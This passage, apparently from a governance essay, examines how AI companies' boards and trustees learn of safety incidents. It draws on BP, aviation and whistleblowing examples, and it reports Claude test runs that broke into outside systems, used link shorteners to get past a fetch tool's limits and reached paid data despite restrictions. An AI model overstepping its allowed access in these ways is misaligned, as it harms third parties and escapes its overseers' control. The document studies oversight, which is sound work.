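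In August, while putting together records for METR, Anthropic found a group of tests that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Software checked about 481 million records for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

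All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic acknowledged "a failure of operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

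Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. During that time the information apparently stayed in a log file, so a rule requiring management to call every director within the hour would have made no difference. If a director had asked in early August how many break-ins there had been, an executive would have answered "three" and believed it. Anthropic corrected the count because it was preparing its records for an outside reviewer.

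After the discoveries, Anthropic notified the affected organisations in all four cases and agreed to work with METR on an independent review. This does not show when the directors or trustees heard, because a company can brief a victim before or after its board. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training. If that is accurate, management also had a costly decision to report.

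Some of the evidence reached the public without Anthropic's help. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. In that case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Any member of the board or the trust could have compared the institute's report with what management told them.

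The less serious cases are harder to place. In October Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website, as in the case of the visa applications
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

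Anthropic considered these much less severe than the break-ins and reported minimal real-world effects. It still briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. This is a useful comparison for setting an internal reporting threshold, since it is hard to argue that a case serious enough for the White House is too minor for the directors and trustees, even if a one-page summary would be enough.

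### Whether the trust has usable power

Critics have doubted the trust's power since long before the share sale. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the terms nor shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The objection was partly about missing evidence, so publishing the terms could answer it.

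Anthropic had already said that it allowed stockholders to override the trust because the trust was an experiment and its design was unlikely to be right at the first attempt. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without it, and the required majority would rise as the trust's power grew. Anthropic's reason is a fair argument for having some way to fix a bad design, but it is less reassuring about the situation the trust exists for, a crisis in which the trustees and the stockholders disagree.

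The certificate of incorporation required the trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares, and loops found no provision in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. loops inferred that any mechanism for dissolving the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The critics were therefore right that a way around the trust probably existed, but shareholders could not simply outvote the trust at a meeting.

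The share sale changed who might use such a route. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Needing the employees' support restrains the founders, because some employees will have seen the incidents and near misses themselves and might know more than the trustees in a dispute over a safety failure. But their careers and savings depend on the company, which could make them reluctant to side with trustees who wanted to slow it down.

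Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him. In October 2026 they were a health executive, a national security specialist, an economist and a physicist, whereas the first group included Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Stubbs should be able to read a technical evaluation critically, and Bernanke has led an institution through a financial crisis. But none of the trustees has spent a career studying how AI systems fail, so they depend more on other people to explain what a failed test means.

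Anthropic never expected the trust to intervene in daily decisions. It expected the board to make the important ones, with most directors accountable to the trust. A defender of the trust could therefore argue that directors need prompt news of a break-in, while trustees need only choose good directors. That is a reasonable division of labour, but Anthropic also said the trust could, for example, ensure that leaders have an incentive to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks or to protect them against attacks by foreign states. Trustees who hear nothing about missed evaluations or security failures cannot tell whether those incentives are working.

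Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust. The report is the first in a planned annual series in which the company assesses itself against its mission. An annual statement of how often management briefed the trustees on incidents, and how soon after each one, would show outsiders a lot about how well informed the trust is without revealing technical secrets.

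### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers have more conventional boards. Alphabet owns Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models. Meta and Microsoft develop models inside much larger businesses, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. The table draws on the companies' governance and safety documents from 2024 and 2025, and their arrangements may have changed since.

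| Company | Board committee with the closest responsibility | Internal group | Who receives information about dangerous models under the 2025 safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Audit and Compliance Committee, as part of general risk | Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council; Google's Trust and Compliance Council | These councils, which review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold |
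| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, as part of general risk | Senior decision-makers who review risk assessments | Those senior decision-makers |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which covers responsible AI | Responsible AI Council, led by senior executives | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or people they delegate to |
| xAI | Not confirmed since it joined SpaceX | Staff assigned as "risk owners" | Law enforcement, if xAI learns of an imminent threat of serious harm |

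The routes in the last column end with executives, internal councils or the police. They mostly cover test results and emergencies, so they are not full incident-reporting rules, and a committee charter or internal response plan could separately require a company to tell its board. Still, a director at one of these companies could not rely on the routes in the table alone to learn about incidents.

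Google DeepMind's arrangement is the most detailed of the four. When testing shows that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of ability, staff write a response plan and one or more of the councils review it, so senior people who did not build the model see it. The trigger is the model's ability, though, so a model well below the threshold could delete a customer's data or get around a monitor without triggering this review.

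Microsoft has the clearest link between AI and a named board committee, but that committee has a broad remit that also includes the environment and public policy. Because it meets a few times a year and has so much to cover, it will normally see a summary of AI risks, which could easily omit a near miss in a training run.

Size creates a similar problem at all of these companies except perhaps xAI, because boards of very large companies tend to hear about risks that could affect the whole business. A break-in by an experimental agent might be the most important event of the year for Anthropic's directors but a minor item at Alphabet, compared with competition cases and attacks on services with billions of users. If Alphabet measured severity only by financial loss, an early warning about loss of control would probably score close to zero. A separate threshold for AI incidents would avoid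 this.

Voting control affects what directors can do once they are informed. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes, although neither is its chief executive. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Anthropic's founders control its general votes, but an advantage of the trust is that they cannot simply replace the directors it has chosen.

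### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta also has an Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. It reviews decisions about what people may post on Meta's social networks, such as Facebook and Instagram, so it has a smaller role in AI safety than its name suggests. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but Meta can reject its wider policy recommendations.

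Meta's Oversight Board decides cases about content, and its members receive information for that purpose. They are not Meta's directors and cannot dismiss the chief executive, approve a model or stop a training run. An engineer who found that an agent had escaped from a test environment could not bring the board a case, because there would be no post to appeal.

The Oversight Board does consider AI-generated content. In 2024 it ruled on an altered video of Joe Biden and criticised Meta's rules on manipulated media as incoherent. A fake video made with one of Meta's models could lead to a similar case, and the members might learn something about how people misuse the model. But they would learn it only after someone had posted the video, and they would have no reason to hear about tests Meta had skipped before releasing the model.

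## Deciding which events a board should see

Anthropic's 2024 policy left an officer to decide which cases of noncompliance were "substantial" enough to report to the board. A reporting threshold replaces some of that discretion with a rule that specifies a kind of event, the level at which it must be reported, who must be told and how soon. For example, if an agent reaches any computer outside its test environment, the head of security might have to tell the chair of the safety committee within 24 hours.

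### Four triggers

The trigger, the condition that sends an event to the board, is the hardest part of the rule to write. Triggers come in four main kinds, and a company can use several together.

| Trigger | What it sends to the board | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Events that did more than a set amount of damage | An agent deletes a customer's records | Near misses, and small events with a common cause |
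| Failure of a safeguard | Any failure of a listed protection, whatever the result | A monitor is off for six hours and nothing happens | Dangers for which the company has no safeguard |
| Repetition | Minor events with the same cause, once they pass a set number | Twenty agents use passwords left in old files | The first event of its kind |
| Departure from procedure | Required steps that staff skipped, delayed or waived | A team releases a model before its review is finished | Harm that happens although everyone followed the rules |

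Every board needs the first trigger, but a rule based on harm alone depends too much on luck. The agent that tried an old password on a customer's payroll system would have behaved the same way whether or not the password still worked, but under a harm rule the board would hear about it only if the agent got in.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied an eight-part test for deciding which AI incidents need an international response to ten cases. In one case, a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but an attacker could have raised it to 4 or 5. A rule based only on severe harm would have excluded the case, but their separate criterion for near misses caught it. The test still excluded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, which they also class as a near miss. Ten hand-picked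 cases cannot establish how often harm-based rules fail, but a board that used such a rule would also miss cases like the exposed database.

They also propose a short list of events that should trigger a report before anyone confirms harm: an AI system helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developers losing control of a system. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

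According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), US nuclear plants must report anything that could have caused a fault in one safeguard, the backup system that removes leftover heat, even if the backup worked or nobody needed it. At an AI company, the equivalent safeguards might include the monitoring software, the network barrier around a test and the rule that a person must approve certain actions.

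The procedure trigger is the easiest to apply because it only requires checking whether the review took place before the release, not estimating what might have happened. This trigger would have brought the skipped review in India to OpenAI's directors in 2022, which a harm rule would not have done.

### An example with 200 events

Suppose a company confirms 200 events in one quarter, and two of them are severe. Another 30 all happened because staff had left passwords in shared files, and agents used them to open folders they did not need. These 30 were minor, and nobody lost any data.

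Under a severity rule, the board sees two items. Adding a rule on repeated causes, with a threshold of 20 events a quarter, makes the password problem a third. The directors read one more item but learn about 32 events instead of two, without being sent the other 168.

The third item may well be the most important. If each password event had a one-in-100 chance of leading to a serious breach, independently of the others, 30 of them would carry about a 26 percent chance of at least one breach, and a year at the same pace would carry about a 70 percent chance. The one-in-100 figure is invented, but small risks add up in this way, and a director who reads about severe events one at a time cannot see the total risk growing.

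The repetition rule works only if staff record causes consistently. If three teams each filed ten of these events, one team under "stolen credentials", another under "permissions error" and the third under "test noise", no group would reach 20. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance, which Gomez and colleagues take as a model, require firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly recommends treating near misses as data about the health of the whole system rather than as isolated anecdotes.

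The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) missed a pattern of this kind near Washington's Reagan National Airport, where an army helicopter and an airliner collided on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reported that investigators had found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft came close there. According to Gizmodo, investigators said such near-collisions were reviewed case by case. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that an automated system had flagged 874 potentially risky events in the area over about three years. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls throughout. The reviewers were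 mostly checking whether each flight had followed the rules.

### What BP's board saw before and after Texas City

The oil company BP provides an unusually full record of what a board learned before a disaster. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, was chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. It read the safety reports that management had given a committee of BP's board for 1999 to 2005.

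The committee had received reports of serious incidents at several plants, including Texas City itself, and the reports for 2002 and 2003 included warnings that sites were not always following the company's own safety rules. But management measured safety mainly by injury rates, and by that measure safety improved by 16 percent in 2003. Most injuries at work come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with the risk of a refinery explosion.

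The number of overdue equipment inspections and the number of leaks would have been more useful. According to the report for 2002, management was going to track both, but neither appears to have been included in the later reports the panel examined. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks were increasing at BP's Toledo refinery and overdue inspections were increasing at its Whiting refinery. BP also combined its figures at each level of management, so the figures that reached the top no longer showed results for individual refineries.

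A repetition trigger might have caught the problem at Texas City. The tower involved in the explosion had 17 start-ups in five years, most of them with abnormally high pressure and liquid levels. Nobody investigated these start-ups as near misses, according to a recommendation from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board that the panel reprinted.

BP also had a warning in 2000, when its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, had three accidents in two weeks. Nobody died or was seriously injured, which the British safety regulator attributed to "good fortune". BP largely treated the accidents as separate events, and the Baker Panel suggested that the company's attention had faded, perhaps because nobody died. The investigations of Grangemouth and Texas City found very similar weaknesses.

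From 2006 the board committee monitored six measures of the risk of a major accident, including leaks, overdue inspections and the share of required risk assessments that sites had completed. The head of safety attended nearly every meeting, whereas his predecessor had typically come twice a year. The committee could have asked for all this before the explosion. The panel did not interview the directors, and its evidence ends in 2006, so its findings are good evidence that the directors were seeing more information, but not that the refineries had become safer.

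The comparison with AI is imperfect. Refinery equipment changes slowly, and engineers broadly know which inspections matter, while an AI company may replace its main model within months. AI companies also have no agreed list of figures to track, but neither did the refining industry, and the panel did not accept this as a reason for BP to wait. A more serious difference is that AI agents can get around their restrictions, as they did repeatedly in 2026, and refinery equipment cannot. A low count from an AI monitor is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low count of leaks.

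### Why more near misses can be good news

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight narrowly avoided crashing after a misunderstanding with air traffic control. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 crashed after a similar misunderstanding. Koteskey points out in *ASRS Reporting* that United had no way to share its near miss with other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to provide one.

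Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System confidential reports of their own mistakes and of hazards they notice. In return, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for an accidental violation, as long as they report it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved, among other conditions. NASA runs the system because the FAA recognised that people would not trust a regulator with such reports, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

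The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reports rose 22-fold because far more people were flying and far more of them knew about the system and trusted it, not because flying became that much more dangerous.

Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System rose from 65,656 in 2020 to 106,087 in 2023, but much of that increase was probably due to air traffic recovering from the pandemic, since NASA had received 107,879 reports in 2019. The comparison with 2020 is therefore only partly convincing as evidence for NASA's view, reported in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, that the 2023 figures were a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture".

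BP's refineries suggest that a high number of near-miss reports is not reliable evidence of safety. Cherry Point reported about 295 near misses a year, eight times as many as Carson. The Baker Panel praised Cherry Point for its open and trusting atmosphere, and suspected that Carson was missing or not reporting many of its near misses. But Texas City reported the most, and its count rose from 701 in 2002 to 1,801 in 2004, the year before the explosion there. In 2004 it had five major incidents but recorded only two events as potential major incidents. That ratio is implausible, and suggests that staff were reporting many near misses but not recognising the dangerous ones.

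To tell better reporting from worse safety, directors can compare the number of reported near misses with the amount of activity. If near misses rise from 40 to 60 while test runs double from 100,000 to 200,000, the rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per 100,000. The panel proposed a similar index for refineries, based on hours worked. Directors can also ask who found the events. If staff reports are rising while automatic alerts stay level, people have probably become more willing to report. If both are rising, the danger may be growing. If a board ties executives' bonuses to a low count, the count will probably be low whether or not safety has improved.

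Aviation's reporting system would not transfer easily to an AI company. A pilot usually knows when a flight has nearly gone wrong, while an engineer may never notice what an AI agent did overnight. Airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's warning helps the others, but AI companies build different models and keep the details private. NASA does not employ the people who send it reports, whereas an AI company that promised its staff the same protection would be asking them to trust their own employer.

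### What a usable report contains

A board report on the 30 password events could fit on a page. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates of occurrence, detection and escalation | First event 3 April; staff noticed on 29 April; management heard on 20 May |
| What is unknown | Whether agents did this before April, when the company began keeping these records |
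| Counts, with the amount of use behind them | 30 events in 60,000 agent tasks, or one in 2,000; no earlier count exists for comparison |
| Overdue repairs | Removal of shared passwords was due on 1 June and is four weeks late |
| Exceptions granted | Two teams may run agents without the usual network barrier until August; the head of security approved both |
| Dissent among staff | Two of five reviewers wanted to stop the tests; the research lead overruled them |

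A director can work out from the three dates that staff took 26 days to notice the problem and another 21 to tell management. A single date would hide both delays, and delay was a large part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach. The entry on what is unknown discourages false confidence. Anthropic made its first count of three break-ins in good faith, but the count was wrong, and a note on which records it had not yet searched would have been a useful warning.

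Reports to the board should cover repairs, because a company can investigate an event well and then fail to fix anything. The Baker Panel wanted BP's executives to be told whenever a refinery missed a deadline for correcting a problem found in an audit, and told again if it missed the extended deadline. A board does not need to hear about every late repair, but it should hear about those that leave a serious risk in place.

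Exceptions can become routine without anyone deciding that they should. At Reagan National, supervisors could let one controller handle both helicopters and aeroplanes, but they had to log the time and the reason until the tower dropped that requirement in 2023. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the collision. Homendy told Congress that the NTSB had concluded that dropping the requirement made supervisors less likely to weigh the risks.

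After a near collision at the same airport in 2013, a group of its controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route where the 2025 accident happened. The group repeated the advice in later years, and members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why it had been turned down. Including such disagreements in board reports would let directors ask for the reason.

### Immediate notice and the quarterly summary

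Directors need immediate notice of an event if they might have to act before their next meeting. An AI agent operating outside the company's control, the theft of model weights and serious harm to someone outside the company all qualify. The first notice will be short and probably wrong in places, so staff should state in it what they don't yet know and when they will send an update.

A quarterly summary is better for repeated causes, rates, late repairs and exceptions, which can be understood only by comparing events over several weeks. It is too slow for urgent news, since the board might not learn of an event on the first day of a quarter until three months later. The aviation system also separates urgent news from the rest, with bulletins for time-critical hazards and "For Your Information" notices for everything else. A pattern can become urgent too. For example, if the company planned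 to give agents wider access next week, the board should learn of the 30 password events before then.

New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms, in the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* (2017), as amended in 2023, requires the chief information security officer to give the firm's governing body both a written report at least once a year and "timely" reports of significant events. The annual report must now include plans for fixing problems, according to the National Law Review. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, notes that the governing body must regularly receive and review management's reports and confirm that the security programme has enough resources. These duties make it harder for directors to treat the report as a formality.

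The rule has a large gap because it lets urgent news go to "the senior governing body or senior officer(s)". A firm can comply by telling only its executives, and the directors might not hear until the annual report. An AI company that copied the rule should leave out "or senior officer(s)".

An AI version of New York's rule would also have to cover what the company's systems do to other people. The existing rule is mainly about protecting a firm's own systems and data. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the developer's own systems may be intact, and a security officer could reasonably conclude that there is nothing to report. Enforcement would differ too, because a regulator can check whether a financial firm's reports exist, while a voluntary rule at an AI company might have nobody but the board to enforce it.

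### Will directors be flooded, or start managing?

Directors have limited time, so each extra report leaves less of it for the others. A board that received all 200 events would probably read only the first few pages. Too many warnings can also do more harm than good. In air traffic control, an estimated 81 to 87 percent of the alerts that warn controllers of a possible collision are nuisance alerts, and Homendy's testimony raises the concern that they make controllers slower to respond to real ones.

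The remedy is to sort the events before they reach the board. The aviation system, for example, had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023 but had issued only 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and they combine reports that describe the same event. An AI company has far fewer events to sort, and in the example above the directors receive three items.

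Whoever sorts the events gains power, and at an AI company that will usually be management. The board can limit this power by setting the threshold itself and having someone independent check a random sample of the events that fell below it. If staff had graded a tenth of the 168 unreported events too low, a sample of ten would include at least one of those misgraded events about two times in three.

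Directors can receive information without taking over the decision, but the worry that they will start managing is also fair. A director who helps choose a repair is badly placed to judge later whether management chose well, and engineers dealing with a breach should not have to wait for a committee. The Baker Panel separated the two roles at BP, with executives responsible for building the safety system and the board responsible for making sure they did. In the password case, the directors should ask why the repair is four weeks late and whether the tests should continue in the meantime. They have no reason to discuss how the company should store its passwords.

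## Ways for information to reach the board without passing through management

Even a well-written reporting threshold depends on managers to apply it, so a second channel that bypasses them can help a good deal, even if it is weak. As a hypothetical example, suppose a serious concern has to pass through four layers of management, and each layer passes on 80 percent of what it receives. About 41 percent of serious concerns then reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If a separate channel, such as a confidential line to a director, carries 30 percent of all serious concerns and fails independently of the first, it picks up 30 percent of those that management lost, or about 18 more in every 100. The total reaching the board rises to about 59 percent.

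In practice, the two channels often miss the same problems. A break-in that nobody noticed cannot be reported through either. An employee who fears dismissal may avoid the hotline as well as the manager, and many people who do use a hotline have already told their manager. If management runs the hotline, an executive who would have blocked a warning can block it there too. If 24 of the 30 concerns that the second channel carries would have reached the board through management anyway, only 47 percent of concerns reach it in total. But a channel used only by people whose managers had blocked them could raise the total to 71 percent.

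| Channel | Who uses it | What it carries | Who controls it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Staff who meet or write to a director | Early warnings and opinions | Staff and directors, though management may choose who attends meetings | It depends on chance, or staff fear the consequences |
| Anonymous reporting | Employees, sometimes contractors | Suspected violations and safety concerns | Usually compliance or legal staff | Those staff keep a report from the board, or somebody identifies its author |
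| Internal audit | The company's auditors | Findings on whether safeguards and reports are reliable | The board, usually through its audit committee | Executives influence the auditors, or the auditors lack technical skill |
| Safety officer | The head of safety or risk | Current risks and disagreements with other executives | Usually the chief executive | The officer fears for the job, or made the decision in question |
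| Outside investigators | Lawyers or technical experts | A detailed account of one event | Whoever hires them and sets the terms | The terms are too narrow, or the findings come too late |

### Direct contact between staff and directors

OpenAI's outside directors learned of the India test because an employee happened to stop one of them in a hallway. Directors can rely less on luck by visiting the offices regularly and meeting engineers they choose themselves, without an executive in the room.

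Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, used this channel deliberately. The team studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo the year before, calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key technical secrets. He showed it to some colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. By his account, the directors pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were very unhappy, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

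OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI told him that he got "a firing and not a warning" because of the earlier warning over the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, thanked him for raising his concerns but said that "this did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

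The public evidence on the reason is therefore one man's detailed account, given after he fell out with his employer, and a short denial from the company, which had an obvious interest in denying it. Both could be partly true if he was punished for the document and the memo made the punishment harsher.

The dates are also puzzling. Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and "shared [it] with our board before he joined", according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. Aschenbrenner, however, placed it after a memo he wrote as an employee. Aschenbrenner may have meant a different incident or learned of this one late. Even if the directors already knew about the breach, the memo gave them an insider's opinion that the company's defences were too weak, which an executive's report of the breach might well have left out.

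If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the channel worked because directors received the memo and acted on it. But afterwards, any colleague who believed his account had a reason not to write to a director. Directors could reduce this deterrent by asking what has happened to each person six months and a year after that person contacted them.

### Anonymous reporting

In the same week as the interview, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, six of whom signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

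The signatories asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- a culture that allows open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after other processes have failed

In return, they accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists.

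One signatory, the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, describes a bad version of such a process in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. In it, employees phone a single director who can tell who is calling and can bury anything embarrassing. He would prefer each report to go to every director at once, and also to a regulator and a government body with technical expertise, so that no single recipient could suppress it.

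The Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024, lets employees exchange messages without giving their names (OpenAI, 2026). But the company's Compliance team runs the line, and under the policy on raising concerns that OpenAI adopted in January, that team also decides with subject experts what to do about a safety concern (OpenAI, 2026). They can send it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If they conclude instead that the right people are already dealing with the concern, the policy gives the employee no way to take it to the SSC.

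OpenAI's policy sets deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving an update only for reports of misconduct, which includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. For other safety concerns, the company promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review is over, and it does not treat the review as a formal investigation. An engineer who thinks a monitor is too weak, but does not accuse anyone of breaking a rule, therefore gets no deadline, even though this kind of concern is the most likely to reveal a near miss.

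OpenAI has also described the route to directors in different ways. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said whistleblowers could report to a board member or board committee. Its January 2026 policy lists managers, Compliance, human resources, lawyers and security investigators, but no director. Its October 2024 policy provided for sending certain categories of misconduct report "directly to the Audit Committee", whereas under the newer policy the company only "may" notify that committee of serious allegations. The newer policy also adds the possible route to the SSC. In its own survey answers, xAI listed managers, lawyers, human resources and government authorities, but no director.

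Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and that reports about him go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She is also a director, so reports about Kaplan reach a board member. But she is an executive and, like Kaplan, a co-founder, so this arrangement would do little to reassure an employee who distrusts the founders as a group. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews, which could reveal such problems.

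AIWI also cites US figures suggesting that internal reporting is risky. About 75 percent of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had first reported internally, as had 95 percent of the people in its documented retaliation cases. By itself, the second figure doesn't show that internal reporting is risky, because if most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too. The gap between the two figures may reflect a real danger, though they describe different groups.

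### The reporting process in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems that the state adopted in September 2025, limits the discretion of the people who run such channels. The relevant text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with extraordinary amounts of computing power. They must do the following:

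1. Provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. Accept reports made in good faith about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the state's transparency rules for AI developers.
3. Update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken.
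4. Share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to inform that person, but it must still inform the other officers and directors. Read literally, the exception does not forbid telling the accused, so a chief executive could still learn about an accusation from the lawyer handling it.

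The quarterly duty is stronger than anything in OpenAI's policy, because Compliance cannot decide that a report made through this process is too minor for the directors. The directors must also receive the response, which lets them judge how well the process works. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as a valuable check on the reporting channel. At OpenAI, the duty is presumably to inform the company's directors, not the Foundation's, so an SSC member who is not on the company's board would depend on Kolter's right to see that board's papers.

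But quarterly updates can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 46 days after staff first noticed their activity, and a report filed just after one update could wait twice that long for the next. The threshold is also high, since a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many near misses fall below that. A skipped review could still qualify if it broke the company's published safety framework, because failing to follow the framework violates the transparency rules.

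The Institute for Law & AI identifies other weaknesses. Only a small group may be able to use the process, which makes the author of an anonymous report easier to guess. The law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the author. OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited such attempts. The law also does not specify who runs the process, so it could be company lawyers or even an executive whom employees might want to accuse. An employee needs only good faith to use the process, but must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists to be protected from retaliation.

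The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for companies of this size, but employees can also sue. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could decide a dispute like Aschenbrenner's. The law less clearly protects a memo sent straight to a director. Its list of recipients includes "a person with authority over the covered employee" but does not name directors, and a single director does not obviously have that authority.

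AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published, but finds no commitment in it to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. The law binds OpenAI regardless, and the company may well comply. But an employee who read only the policy would not know that the directors are supposed to see the report.

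### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a team inside the company that checks whether its controls work and reports to the board. In the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk, the first line is the people who make the product, such as the researchers who train a model, and who are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as security and compliance, who help and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line, and it can judge the work of the other two because auditors take no part in either.

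Schuett, who had already applied the model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), explains how auditors would help a board that depends on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, while the head of audit tells them how far they can trust that estimate. Auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff, and check whether a company follows its safety framework in substance or only in form. They would also be well placed to check a sample of the events that management had graded too minor for the board. Schuett suggests that they could receive whistleblowers' reports as well, so the anonymous line would go to people who answer to the directors.

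When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he was relying on public information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of governance, which includes escalation and the power to override a decision. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but are expensive and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, and are probably the most useful for finding out why information isn't reaching the board. An auditor at OpenAI in early 2026 could have picked a few old alerts and traced how far up each had gone, which might have exposed the weak escalation before the Hugging Face breach did.

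A yearly audit would be too slow on its own. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. They consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits as alternatives, though more frequent checks take more of the safety teams' time.

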